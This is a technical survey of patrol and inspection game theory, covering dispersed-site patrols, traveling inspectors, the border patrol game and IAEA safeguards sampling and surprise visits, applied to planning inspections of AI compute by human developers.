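The proof starts with one site that receives a share r of the patroller's effort. Let w(t) be the expected time to detection for an attack that begins at time t. Mellor and colleagues show that the average of 1/w(t) over a full cycle is λr, however the patroller arranges the effort. The average of w(t) therefore can't be smaller than the reciprocal, 1/(λr), and equals it only if w(t) is constant. Steady effort is best because a burst of searching saves less time than the gaps around it add. The patroller then chooses the shares so that 1/(λᵢrᵢ) is the same at every site, since otherwise moving some effort to the worst-protected site would help.

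With travel time, the patroller can search only one site at a time and must decide how long to stay. In a simple cycle, the patroller visits each site once per round, along the shortest closed route. Let x be the length of each visit to a site, y the time away between visits, and q = e^(−λx) the probability that a full visit misses an existing attack. The formula for the expected time to detection can be written as

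1/λ + (y/(x + y)) · (1/λ + y/2 + yq/(1 − q)).

The first 1/λ is the search time needed to find the attack, and the rest is time the patroller spends elsewhere. An attack begins during an absence with probability y/(x + y), and the patroller then takes y/2 on average to return. Each visit that misses the attack adds another full absence, which contributes yq/(1 − q) on average. The 1/λ inside the brackets comes from attacks that begin during a visit and outlast it.

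Mellor and colleagues computed the best visit length for two sites with a detection rate of 1, using three different travel times. The last three columns of this table follow from their model.

| Travel time between sites | Best visit length | Time at each site | Time traveling | Chance that a visit misses | Expected time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Continuous split | 50% | 0% | Not applicable | 2.00 |
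| 1 | 2.709 | 36.5% | 27.0% | 6.7% | 3.34 |
| 2 | 3.323 | 31.2% | 37.6% | 3.6% | 4.39 |
| 3 | 3.731 | 27.7% | 44.6% | 2.4% | 5.41 |

As the sites get farther apart, the best visits get longer but coverage falls. Visits lengthen because a missed attack continues until the patroller returns, which takes longer when the sites are farther apart. But after 3.731 units of time the patroller would find 97.6% of attacks already under way, and staying longer mainly delays the visit to the other site. When travel time triples from 1 to 3, the best visit therefore grows by only 38%, and travel takes up more of the cycle.

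Better detection tools also help less when sites are far apart. At a travel time of 1, doubling the detection rate shortens the best visit from 2.709 to 1.661 and reduces the expected time to detection from 3.34 to about 2.20. Without travel, the expected time would halve, from 2 to 1. The shorter visits also raise the share of the cycle spent travelling from 27.0% to 37.6%.

Travel weakens the inverse-proportion rule too. Suppose three sites are each one unit of travel time from the others and have detection rates of 1, 1 and 2. If travel were instantaneous, the third site would need half as much effort as each of the others, and the expected time to detection would be 2.5. With travel time included, the best visits last 2.304, 2.304 and 1.284, so the third site gets 56% as much effort as each of the others, and the expected time to detection rises to 4.723.

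### Choosing a route

On a line, a patroller following a simple cycle passes the middle sites on the return trip without searching them. In a sweep cycle, the patroller searches in both directions. Mellor and colleagues prove that a patroller should search each site for the same length of time on the way out and on the way back, and that the best sweep always beats the best simple cycle on a line. For three evenly spaced sites with unit distances and a detection rate of 1, sweeping reduces the expected time to detection from 5.932 to 5.657. If the same three sites form a triangle with equal sides, the simple cycle is better, with an expected time of 5.333.

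Neither a simple cycle nor repeated visits within a cluster is always best. Data centers often stand in clusters, and one of the paper's examples has two pairs of sites, with short trips within each pair and long trips between them. On the best simple cycle, a patroller takes 21.366 on average to detect an attack. Visiting both sites of a pair twice before crossing to the other pair reduces this average by about 23%, to 16.527. In a compact network of four sites, the same pattern is slightly worse than the simple cycle, at 8.567 against 8.136. The general problem remains unsolved, so an inspectorate would have to compare candidate routes on its own map.

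These schedules also rely on the attacker not knowing where the patroller is. But a developer would know when inspectors left its data center. In the two-site example with a travel time of 3, a violation that began when the inspectors left would last 10.97 on average, about twice the 5.41 in the table.

*Optimal Patrol to Detect Attacks at Dispersed Heterogeneous Locations* (McGrath, 2013) found that the best policy against a strategic attacker is usually random when attacks end after a limited time. The patroller picks the next site at random, with probabilities that can depend on how long ago each site was last visited. Calculating this policy exactly became impractical beyond about five sites because the computer must track all those times. McGrath's approximate method chooses at random among several short routes. In his experiments, it came close to the best achievable result with far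 less computing.

### The traveling inspector

If travel costs money as well as time, the model has to track where the inspector was last. *Player Aggregation in the Traveling Inspector Model* (Filar, 1985) does this with a stochastic game, a repeated game whose payoffs depend on a changing state, which here is the last site inspected. In each period, the inspector chooses the next site while each site's manager chooses a level of violation from a finite list. The managers know where the inspector was last but not where the next visit will be.

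Only the inspector's choices change the state, which makes the game much easier to solve. There is always an equilibrium in which the inspector chooses the next site using fixed probabilities that depend only on the last location. *The traveling inspector model* (Filar and Schultz, 1986) reduces the zero-sum version to a fairly simple linear program.

Filar also showed that one can treat all the managers as a single opponent without changing the equilibria. This works because each manager's payoff depends only on that manager's own violation and on what the inspector does. Rival AI developers might not meet this condition, because the advantage of exceeding a cap could depend on whether competitors exceed it too.

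Filar's model can include both fares and lost time, and his numerical example is about lost time. Smugglers send guns through three sites, and the shipments arrive at random between noon and midnight. A trip between sites takes up part of that period, as much as 60% of it between sites 1 and 3, and no site is guarded during the trip. The inspector gains 2k for seizing a shipment of k guns and loses k for missing it.

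Without an inspector, the smugglers would gain 600 guns a day. Under best play they gain a net 148.57, about three-quarters less. The inspector's next site depends on the last one. After inspecting site 2, for instance, the inspector goes to site 1 with probability 0.190, stays with probability 0.333 and goes to site 3 with probability 0.476.

When the inspector was last at site 3, the smugglers always send guns through site 1, because an inspector travelling there would miss most of the day's arrivals. At site 3 itself, they sometimes send a smaller load than they could. Gains and losses in this game are proportional to the load, so only the average load matters, as with the linear fine in Katsikas and colleagues' model.

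### When the last location should matter

*Repeated Games with Switching Costs* (Tsodikovich, Venel and Zseleva, 2021) examines how the best schedule changes as the penalty for moving rises. In its zero-sum games, one player pays the other whenever it changes its action, on top of the ordinary payoff. This fits travel time, because the violator benefits while the inspector is travelling. A fare goes to an airline, so treating it as a gain to the violator is a cautious assumption.

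They compared schedules that depend on the last location with schedules that use the same probabilities in every period. The comparison has a few clear cases:

- If moves are cheap and the game without movement costs has only one best strategy, the player should usually keep that strategy and ignore the last location.
- If every move is expensive enough, the player should choose one location and stay there.
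- If each side has only two options, the last location never matters. The player should either act as if moves were free or never move.
- If some moves are free, a schedule that uses them can be better at any positive price for the others.

When travel costs fall between the low and high cases, memory can help. One of the paper's examples amounts to a hiding game with three places, A, B and C. The hider loses 1 when the searcher picks the right place. The travel cost is m between A and B, 2m between A and C, and 3m between B and C.

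| Movement cost m | Best rule for the hider |
|---|---|
| Below 1/6 | Choose each place with probability 1/3 |
| 1/6 to 3/13 | After B, choose A or B with equal probability; otherwise choose each place with probability 1/3 |
| 3/13 to 1 | Choose A or B with equal probability and never use C |
| Above 1 | Stay in one place |

Only the second rule uses the last location. At m = 0.2, using it reduces the hider's average loss from 0.600 to 0.587, or about 2%. The table also illustrates the general result that the best rule stays the same over a range of movement costs and changes only at certain points. A small rise in these costs would therefore seldom require a new schedule, and an inspectorate would not need to know them exactly.

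Memory can be worth more if the inspector wants to deter violations. Suppose an inspector visits one of two sites in each period, and each developer complies if the probability of a visit is at least 0.2. An inspector who ignores the last location and deters both developers moves least often by visiting one site with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, which means moving in 32% of periods. An inspector who stays put with probability 0.8 and moves with probability 0.2 also visits each site with probability at least 0.2, but moves in only 20% of periods. The average cost falls from 0.32m to 0.20m, even if the developers always know where the inspector was last.

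This is consistent with the result for two options because the developers here have a third option, which is to comply. The inspector only has to keep both probabilities above a threshold and can use any slack to save on travel.

Schedules without memory, in which the inspector draws each location independently, are simpler to follow but harder to optimize. The probability of a move from i to j is the product of two of the inspector's own probabilities, so the average movement cost is quadratic in those probabilities. *Computing mixed strategies equilibria in presence of switching costs* (Liuzzi, Locatelli and colleagues, 2020) proves that finding the best ones is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large case. The paper also notes that, in practice, a guard told to go from one end of a building to the other will be tempted to check the rooms on the way, which departs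 from the planned probabilities.

Liuzzi and colleagues propose converting lost time into a travel cost. If a move keeps a player idle for k rounds, one can subtract k times the average payoff of a round from that player's payoff. This gives roughly the right long-run average for the inspector, but it doesn't capture what the violator can do during the gap. Suppose that in the two-site example each move takes a full period. A developer who sees the inspector at the other site then knows that no visit can happen in the next period, and can safely commit a violation that takes one period, whatever probabilities the inspector uses. If moving took no time, the inspector could still deter the violation by moving often enough, however large the travel cost.

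In the border patrol game of Darlington and others, movement is a cost of this kind, so the results would fit an inspectorate with local staff better than one with a single traveling team.

### Violators who choose how long to continue

A violator can also choose the size of a violation by deciding when to stop. In *Patrol Security Game* (Yang, Weng and colleagues, 2024), the attacker chooses the time, place and duration of an attack, and gains something in each period until it ends. If the patroller arrives before then, the attacker keeps the gains so far but incurs a penalty. The patroller commits in advance to a schedule that the attacker knows. Depending on the version of the game, the attacker can also observe the patroller's position at all times, only the moment when the patroller leaves the chosen site, or nothing.

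If there is no penalty, the attacker should continue until caught. If every period is also worth the same, the patroller wants to return quickly. This means keeping the longest expected return time short when the attacker can see the patroller leave. A regular tour of the sites is best when the attacker sees nothing and all sites are equally far apart. When the penalty is high, a more random schedule helps because even a small chance of a visit can make an attack unprofitable.

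A single site is enough to show the effect. Let each day of violation be worth 1, and let the inspector visit once every eight days on average, either on every eighth day or at random with probability 1/8 each day. Under the payoff rules of Yang and colleagues, the violator's best expected gain is:

| Penalty if caught | Every eighth day, violator sees inspector leave | Every eighth day, violator sees nothing | Random days |
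|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4.5 | 8 |
| 5 | 7 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Regular visits work best against a violator who can't see the inspector's movements, because they avoid long gaps between inspections. If the violator can see the inspector leave, regular visits fail to deter violations however large the penalty is, because the violator knows that no one will inspect the site for the next seven days.

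The schedule also determines how much the violator does. With random visits, each additional day is worth 1 to the violator and carries an expected penalty of 1/8 of the full amount, so the violator either continues until caught or never starts. With regular visits, the risk grows as the next visit approaches, so the violator may stop partway. A violator who saw the inspector leave does best to stop after seven days, while one who saw nothing and faces a penalty of 5 does best to stop after three.

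Yang and colleagues propose several compromises between regular and random patrols. In one, the patroller follows a short tour but skips each site with a fixed probability. Raising that probability makes return times harder to predict but also longer. In tests on artificial data and real crime records, the attacker gained less against their methods than against earlier patrol algorithms.

The comparison changes again if a violation is worth nothing until it is complete, as may be true of a training run. Suppose every visit detects any violation under way. If visits take place every eighth day, a five-day run that starts just after one always escapes them, but it escapes random visits only 51% of the time. A ten-day run never escapes the regular visits but escapes the random ones 26% of the time. Regular inspections are therefore better against any violation that takes longer than the interval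 between them, even if the violator knows the timetable.

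## The border patrol game with movement costs and a chosen quantity

Darlington, Glazebrook and colleagues (2022), in *A stochastic game framework for patrolling a border*, combine the movement costs in Filar's game with the smuggler's choice of how much to ship in Hohzaki's. Filar's violators also choose a level of violation, but from a finite list, whereas smugglers in the new game can send any quantity between nothing and a full load. The paper later appeared under the same title in the European Journal of Operational Research (2023). Darlington's doctoral thesis, *The Border Patrol Game* (2024), contains a version of the journal article, with extra examples and an extension to several patrollers.

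### States, actions and payoffs

The border has n sites, with one smuggler at each. Time passes in steps, such as hours or days. The patroller begins each step at the site she guarded last, and this location is the state of the game. She then chooses a site b to guard, possibly the same one. Meanwhile, the smuggler at each site i chooses a quantity aᵢ from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most he can send in one step. The smugglers know where the patroller was last but not where she is going.

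The patroller catches everything at the site she guards and nothing anywhere else. A load that gets through site i earns the smuggler rᵢ per unit. A smuggler she catches loses his load and pays a penalty C(a), which is zero for an empty load and rises with the quantity. If the patroller was last at site s, her payoff for the step is

C(a_b) − (the sum of rᵢaᵢ over all the other sites) − m(s, b),

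where m(s, b) is the movement cost. The smugglers together receive the negative of the first two terms, and the movement cost goes to nobody in the game.

Suppose, for example, that there are three sites, that r = 1 and C(a) = 4a at each, and that every smuggler sends a full load. If the patroller moves to a neighboring site, she gains 4 from the smuggler she catches, loses 1 to each of the other two, and incurs a movement cost of 1. Her payoff is 1, and the smugglers' combined payoff is -2.

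The game never ends, but each player discounts future payoffs by a factor γ per step. Most of the examples use γ = 0.9, so a payoff counts 90% as much if it comes one step later. A loss of 1 in every step then adds up to 10.

### Why smugglers ignore the future

Let π be the probability that the patroller guards a particular site, given where she was last. The smuggler there expects

(1 − π)ra − πC(a),

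and his best response is the quantity a that maximizes this. The expression equals ra − π(ra + C(a)), so losing the load works like an additional penalty proportional to its size.

The formula has no term for later steps. A shipment today could affect the smuggler's later payoffs only by changing where the patroller will be, but she will be at the site she just chose to guard, whatever he ships. Her schedule depends only on her location, so he can't make her less watchful tomorrow by holding back today. Game theorists call this a single-controller game because only one player's actions change the state.

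Darlington and colleagues draw three conclusions from this property. First, how much the smugglers discount the future makes no difference. Second, the equilibria are the same whether the smugglers cooperate or act separately, as in Filar's model. Third, one can pretend that the smugglers receive the patroller's movement costs. They can't influence those costs, so their best responses don't change, but the game becomes zero-sum and much easier to solve.

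The third result also means that the patroller neither gains nor loses by announcing her schedule. The smugglers' best response to any schedule is also the worst one for her. Inspector leadership helped in the basic inspection game because a caught violation hurt both sides. Here the patroller gains exactly what a caught smuggler loses, so she has no reason to prefer deterring him to catching him.

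### All or nothing, or something in between

As with a developer's excess, the smuggler's choice depends on how the penalty curves. Suppose first that it is linear or concave. The smuggler's expected gain (1 − π)ra is a straight line in a. Subtracting a concave penalty from a straight line leaves a convex curve, one that never rises above the straight line joining its ends. Its highest point is therefore at a = 0 or a = 1. Comparing the two, an empty load is worth 0 and a full load is worth (1 − π)r − πC(1), so the smuggler sends a full load if

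π < r/(r + C(1))

and nothing if π is above that threshold. With r = 1 and C(1) = 4, the threshold is 0.2. If π equals the threshold, a strictly concave penalty makes him indifferent between a full load and nothing. A linear one makes every quantity equally good.

The threshold depends only on the penalty for a full load. Darlington and colleagues show that, as a result, replacing a concave penalty with a straight line between the same endpoints does not change the patrol. For a load of 1/16, a penalty of 4√a is four times as high as 4a, but it would deter no additional smuggling.

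If the penalty is strictly convex, subtracting it from a straight line gives a strictly concave curve. If two different quantities were both best, the quantity halfway between them would be better, so only one quantity can be best. The smuggler therefore has no reason to randomize, and in equilibrium he sends a single quantity for each location of the patroller.

For C(a) = 4a² and r = 1, setting the slope of his payoff to zero gives a = (1 − π)/(8π), up to a maximum of 1:

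| Visit probability π | Best load if the penalty is 4a | Best load if the penalty is 4a² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 0.20 | Any quantity | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.13 |

(In their proof for convex penalties, Darlington and colleagues leave out the π in front of C(a). The proof still works, but the printed formula would give the wrong quantities.)

Even with a convex penalty, the smuggler sometimes sends a full load or nothing. Under 4a², he sends a full load whenever π is at most 1/9. He stops completely only if the patroller is certain to come, because the penalty for the first small amount is close to zero. A penalty of 2a + 2a² also reaches 4 for a full load, but it starts with a positive slope. The smuggler then sends a full load if π is below 1/7, nothing if it is above 1/3, and a partial load in between.

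### How the patroller divides her visits

The patroller wants the schedule with the best worst case. Let V(s) be her total expected payoff, with future steps discounted, when she starts at site s and both sides play optimally. It satisfies

V(s) = max over schedules of Σ_b [ −(smuggler b's best expected payoff) + π_b(γV(b) − m(s, b)) ].

Each term of the sum depends on the visit probability at only one site, and the sites are linked only by the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. The patroller can therefore build a schedule by assigning probability in small increments, giving each one to the site where it helps most. To find V, one starts with a guess, solves for the best schedule at every location, and uses the results as the next guess. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this kind of procedure converges.

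With a linear or concave penalty, the slices can be large. Up to the threshold, each unit of visit probability reduces the smuggler's expected payoff by r + C(1). Past the threshold he sends nothing, so further visits have no effect on him. The patroller raises the visit probability to the threshold one site at a time, starting where r + C(1) − m(s, b) + γV(b) is highest. She stops when she runs out of probability or when it is better used to wait at a site that is easy to reach and well placed for later moves.

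With this shortcut, Darlington and colleagues solved the game for a line of 15 sites in 0.28 seconds. The next best method took 120 seconds and a standard linear program took 767. With a convex penalty, the slices have to stay small and the solution is approximate. At the finest setting they tried, the faster of two methods took about ten minutes for 15 sites.

### Six sites in a line

In Example 1, the sites form a line, every site has r = 1, and the penalty is 4a. The movement cost is the square of the distance, so it is 1 for a move to the next site, 4 for a move of two sites and 9 for three. The threshold is 0.2 at every site, so deterring smuggling at all six would take a total probability of 1.2, which one patroller could not provide even if movement were free.

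Solving the game with these parameters gives the following equilibrium, which reproduces the published score. Sites 4 to 6 mirror sites 1 to 3.

| Patroller last at | | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Site 4 | Site 5 | Site 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | Visit probability | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Chance of a full load | 0.02 | 0 | 0.55 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Site 2 | Visit probability | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
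| | Chance of a full load | 0.42 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Site 3 | Visit probability | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| | Chance of a full load | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 1 |

Smugglers always send a full load where the visit probability is below 0.2 and never send one where it is above 0.2. Where it is exactly 0.2, they randomize, shipping more often at sites where the patroller's movement cost is higher.

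From site 3, the patroller sometimes visits site 5 but never site 1, although both are two sites away. Up to the threshold, each unit of visit probability is worth 5 at either site and has a movement cost of 4, for an immediate gain of 1. But site 1 is an end site, so she can reach fewer sites from it at low movement cost in the next step. Her expected total is −32.99 from site 3, −33.26 from site 2 and −34.51 from site 1. After discounting, finishing at site 5 instead of staying at site 3 lowers her expected total by 0.25, which leaves a small net gain. Finishing at site 1 lowers it by 1.37, which results in a net loss.

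The same reasoning explains why she usually leaves site 1 for site 2. The move costs 1 and improves her later prospects by 1.12. Darlington's thesis includes a variant with γ = 0.5, where the future counts for less and she stays at site 1 with probability 0.6.

Another variant doubles the penalty to 8a, which lowers the threshold to 1/9. The thresholds for the six sites then add up to only 0.67, so the patroller could deter smuggling everywhere. She doesn't, because the movement costs to the far sites are too high. From site 3, for example, she never goes to site 6. Her average loss falls from 33.6 to about 26.4.

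### The same line with a convex penalty

Example 2 changes only the penalty, to 4a². Solving it numerically gives this schedule, again with sites 4 to 6 as mirror images:

| Patroller last at | | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Site 4 | Site 5 | Site 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | Visit probability | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Load | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Site 2 | Visit probability | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
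| | Load | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 1 | 1 |
| Site 3 | Visit probability | 0 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0 |
| | Load | 1 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 1 |

The visit probabilities are no longer multiples of 0.2, and the patroller is much more likely to stay at an end of the border. Under the linear penalty, she gained nothing by guarding a site more often than the threshold required, so she put all her spare probability on the best-placed site. Under the convex penalty, each extra visit makes the smuggler carry a little less, with diminishing returns, so she spreads her visits more evenly between sites 1 and 2.

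Smugglers also send more in total under the convex penalty. When the patroller was last at site 3, they send about 4.0 loads per step, compared with 3.3 under the linear penalty. Her average loss is 14% higher, at 38.3. The two penalties are equal for a full load, but the convex one is lower for smaller loads.

### A ring with unequal sites

In Example 3, six sites form a ring with rewards of 3, 2, 1, 1, 2 and 3, and the penalty is again 4a. The thresholds are 3/7 for each of the two most valuable sites, 1/3 for each of the next two and 1/5 for each of the last two. They add up to 1.92 across all six sites, so the patroller can provide only about half the coverage that deterrence would require.

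She concentrates on sites 1 and 6, which are neighbors on the ring. From site 1, she next guards sites 1 and 6 with probability 3/7 each and site 2 with probability 1/7. From site 2, she stays or moves to site 1 or site 6. Once she reaches this part of the ring, she never guards sites 3 and 4 again, and the smugglers there send a full load in every step.

Darlington and colleagues describe the movement cost in this example as the shorter distance around the ring, but their scores match the square of that distance. If the cost were the unsquared distance, a patroller who ignored movement costs would score about −59.8, better than the −60.110 they report for the best possible patrol.

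### What planning ahead is worth

To measure the value of the full model, Darlington and colleagues compared three patrollers. The first ignores movement costs when choosing a schedule, though she still incurs them. The second counts the cost of her next move but not the value of being at the new site afterwards. The third plans ahead, counting both. Each patroller's score is her expected total against smugglers who respond optimally, averaged over the six starting sites.

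| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores movement costs | −68.333 | −73.958 | −64.238 |
| Counts the next move only | −34.000 | −38.743 | −61.189 |
| Plans ahead | −33.587 | −38.282 | −60.110 |
| Loss avoided by counting the next move | 50.2% | 47.6% | 4.7% |
| Further loss avoided by planning ahead | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.8% |

Darlington and colleagues write that the full model still brings a "very significant benefit" once the patroller counts movement costs. Their figures don't support this. In Examples 1 and 2, almost 99% of the improvement comes from counting the next move. In Example 3 the share is 74%, but the total improvement is only 6.4%. With the plain ring distance, planning ahead would reduce the loss in Example 3 by only about 0.1%.

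The benefit of counting movement costs in Example 1 also depends on an arbitrary choice of baseline. The score of −68.333 is for a patroller who picks each site with probability 1/6, but if movement were free, any schedule that visited no site with probability above 0.2 would be equally good. One such schedule picks sites 1 to 5 with probability 0.2 each and never visits site 6. With movement costs included, it scores −51.2, and counting the next move would reduce that loss by a third instead of a half. A patroller who never moved would score −50. Example 2 has no such ties, so its reduction of nearly half is more reliable.

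Splitting the losses in Example 1 shows what the patroller changes:

| | Smugglers' net gain | Movement costs | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores movement costs | 10.0 | 58.3 | 68.3 |
| Counts the next move only | 20.0 | 14.0 | 34.0 |
| Plans ahead | 21.3 | 12.3 | 33.6 |

A patroller who counts movement costs cuts them by three-quarters but accepts twice as much smuggling. One who also plans ahead cuts them slightly more and accepts slightly more smuggling.

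For a border like this one, a simple rule is therefore nearly as good as the full solution. The patroller visits each site up to its threshold if the movement cost is less than r + C(1), and otherwise stays where she is. But the rule can fail badly when sites differ greatly in value and movement costs are high. Suppose there are two sites with rewards of 1 and 10, a penalty of 1 for a full load, and a movement cost of 15. A patroller at the less valuable site who counts only the next move will never leave, because a step at the other site is worth at most 11. She loses 10 in every step, or 100 in total. A patroller who plans ahead will probably move at once, and her total loss is about 25.

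### The assumptions behind the results

The results rest on several assumptions, some of which may not suit an inspectorate for AI compute:

- **Movement costs money but no time.** The patroller can reach any site by the next step and guards it for the whole step.
- **Detection is certain.** A patroller at the right site catches the entire load.
- **Gains are proportional.** Twice the load earns twice the reward, and both sides know the reward at each site.
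- **Interests are opposed.** Apart from movement costs, whatever one side gains, the other loses, including the penalty.
- **Capture has no lasting effect.** A smuggler who pays the penalty can send another full load in the next step.
- **Sites are independent.** A successful shipment at one site does not change the value of a shipment at another.
- **Loads do not accumulate.** A smuggler who sends nothing today can't send twice as much tomorrow.
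- **There is only one patroller.**

Darlington's thesis examines two of these. In a separate one-step game without movement costs, each successful smuggler earns less as more of them succeed. Smugglers who cooperate avoid flooding their own market, so they never attack more often than selfish smugglers who can communicate, and they earn at least as much.

Adding patrollers makes the main game much harder to solve. The probability that someone guards a site now depends on all the patrollers' joint movements, so the sum no longer splits into one term per site. With two patrollers and 20 sites, there are about 420 million combinations of patrol moves and all-or-nothing shipments. Darlington compared a method that improves the schedule gradually with giving each patroller half of the border. On ten sites, the gradual method soon did better. On 20 sites, with the patrollers starting at opposite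 ends, it eventually did better, but only by a small margin.

Darlington leaves stockpiling for future work. If smugglers could save unsent goods for a larger shipment, their choices would also change the state of the game. The best response would then have to account for the future, and the threshold r/(r + C(1)) would no longer follow.

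## What working inspectorates do

In the border patrol game, a patroller at the right site catches every violation. Real inspectors can seldom be sure of that, and they have to decide how much checking is enough. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has decades of experience with violations of different sizes. Public transport companies have better data on what an hour of inspection produces, because their inspectors catch violators every day.

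### Significant quantities and deadlines

The IAEA measures diversion in significant quantities. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material a country would need to make a nuclear bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. It is 8 kg for plutonium, and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. A country that secretly removes 1 kg of plutonium has broken its agreement, but the IAEA plans its inspections around the loss of 8 kg.

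Each material also has a timeliness goal, the period within which inspectors should detect such a loss. The IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that the goal for highly enriched uranium is one month. The goal is three months for plutonium in spent fuel and about a year for low-enriched uranium, because a country would need longer to turn these materials into a weapon. Planners also set a target probability of detection, and have traditionally treated 90% as high, 50% as medium and 20% as low.

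The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains how the agency now sets its detection targets. For each country, staff map the routes to a weapon, including misusing declared plants and building secret ones, and estimate how long each would take. Routes of two years or less count as near-term, and those of five years or more as long-term. The agency sets higher targets for shorter routes and more sensitive materials, and therefore checks them more often and more intensively. By mid-2025 it had applied the method to 45 countries. For almost all of them, the expected number of visits stayed the same or fell.

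In this system, the size of a violation affects how hard inspectors look for it. Governments decide on sanctions case by case, so there is no fixed table of penalties that rise with the number of kilograms missing. In the earlier models' terms, the IAEA controls the detection probability λ(a) but has little influence over the penalty function C(a).

### How many items to check

Suppose a store holds N sealed containers and the operator has falsified r of them. An inspector who checks n containers at random misses any particular false one with probability 1 − n/N, and misses all r with a probability of about (1 − n/N)ʳ. If β is the largest acceptable chance of missing them all, the inspector needs

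n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/r)).

For 100 containers and β = 0.05, this gives about 95 checks if one container is false and about 26 if ten are. The table also shows the number of checks for a less demanding target, rounded to the nearest whole number.

| False containers out of 100 | Checks for a 95% chance of detection | Checks for a 50% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 50 |
| 2 | 78 | 29 |
| 5 | 45 | 13 |
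| 10 | 26 | 7 |
| 20 | 14 | 3 |

The rule slightly overestimates the number of checks needed, because the inspector never checks the same container twice. With ten false containers, 25 checks are enough by exact calculation.

The significant quantity determines r. If each container holds 4 kg of plutonium, an operator who wants 8 kg can empty two of them. The inspector then needs 78 checks, but a crude instrument can detect an empty container. The operator can instead take 10% from each of 20 containers. The inspector then needs only 14 checks, but each requires an instrument precise enough to detect a 10% shortfall. Inspectors have to plan for both, so they usually combine many quick measurements with a few accurate ones.

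Random sampling also affects which size of violation is best for the operator. By the same rule, 26 checks detect one false container with probability 0.26, two with probability 0.45, five with 0.78 and ten with 0.95. Each additional false container adds less to the risk of detection than the one before. If the penalty is fixed and the gain is proportional to the number of false containers, the operator's best choice is therefore again all or nothing. If the penalty also rises in proportion to that number, the expected penalty is convex up to about seven false containers and almost linear after that, so a small diversion can be the best choice.

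A clean sample is weak evidence against small violations. If one container in the store is false, inspectors who check 26 will miss it 74% of the time. The formula also covers only the containers on the operator's list, so material in an undeclared building cannot be selected, however large the sample.

### Random and short-notice visits

Inspectors can sample periods of time the way they sample containers. At some fuel fabrication plants, the operator regularly declares to the IAEA what material has arrived and what is about to leave, before knowing whether an inspector will come. The operator also has to keep the material on site for an agreed period. Inspectors arrive at random with little notice and compare the material with the declaration. A few visits can cover a whole year's production because inspectors might check any declaration.

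Countries that have accepted an additional protocol, an agreement that widens the IAEA's rights, also allow complementary access, which lets inspectors visit places outside the routine schedule. Inspectors typically give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*, the agency used complementary access 183 times in 2018, in about 6% of its 3,011 field verifications.

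The IAEA describes better randomization as one key to keeping inspections effective within its resources. It sensibly does not publish the visit probabilities, so outsiders can't check whether the schedules resemble those in the theory.

### The best date for one surprise visit

Nuclear plants have a thorough stocktaking about once a year. Extra visits between stocktakings, called interim inspections, are meant to detect diversion of nuclear material sooner. Krieger (2008), in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game*, analyzes a year with one interim inspection. At the beginning of the year, the operator chooses when to start a violation and the inspector chooses when to visit. The first visit after the violation starts always detects it. The operator wants to maximize the delay before detection, and the inspector wants to minimize it.

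If the visit is always in the middle of the year, the operator can start a violation on the first day or just after the visit, and detection takes six months. The best random schedule reduces the expected time to detection to 1/e of a year, about 4.4 months.

That schedule comes from making the operator indifferent between starting a violation at time s, measured as a fraction of the year, and waiting a moment longer. Waiting shortens the delay before detection by that moment. But if the visit happens during the wait, the operator escapes it and gains the rest of the year, 1 − s. The two effects balance if the probability of a visit per unit of time is 1/(1 − s). This probability rises as the year goes on and adds up to 1 by time 1 − 1/e, or about 7.6 months. The inspector never visits after that date, since the stocktaking is close enough. The operator starts the violation on the first day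 with probability 1/e and otherwise at a random time in the same period.

The inspector can get most of this benefit by choosing among twelve possible dates, which gives an expected delay of about 4.7 months. With only two dates, the expected delay is six months, the same as for a fixed visit.

However, the gain from randomness depends on the operator not reacting to the visit. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes on-site inspections, which the operator can see, from unobserved checks such as remote surveillance. An operator who can see the visit may wait for it and then start the violation. If the visit comes, on average, a fraction t of the way through the year, starting on the first day gives an expected detection delay of t, and waiting gives 1 − t. One of these is always at least half a year, so with a single visible visit, a random date is no better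 than a fixed date in the middle of the year.

In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) adds inspection errors to the case of a visible visit. If the visit misses a violation with probability β, the best date is (1 − β)/(2 − β) and the expected delay is 1/(2 − β), both in years. A visit that misses half of violations should come after four months, and the expected delay is eight months. The earlier date compensates for the chance that the visit misses a violation from the first day, which then continues until the end of the year.

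These delays also determine the penalty needed for deterrence. If the operator's gain grows steadily with time, the penalty must exceed a full year's gain when there is no interim visit, half a year's gain when there is one visit that catches every violation, and eight months' gain when that visit misses half of them. False alarms raise the required penalty because they also impose losses on operators that comply.

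### Inspection days, cost and travel

The IAEA reports that in 2023 it spent 14,302 days in the field on 3,136 verifications, and that 1,367 facilities and other locations were under its safeguards. Safeguards had a regular budget of €162 million and another €28 million from voluntary contributions. The figures for 2018, from a page published by ANS, the American Nuclear Society, make it possible to see how the work has changed:

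| | 2018 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities and other locations | 1,314 | 1,367 | +4% |
| Significant quantities under safeguards | 212,814 | 235,939 | +11% |
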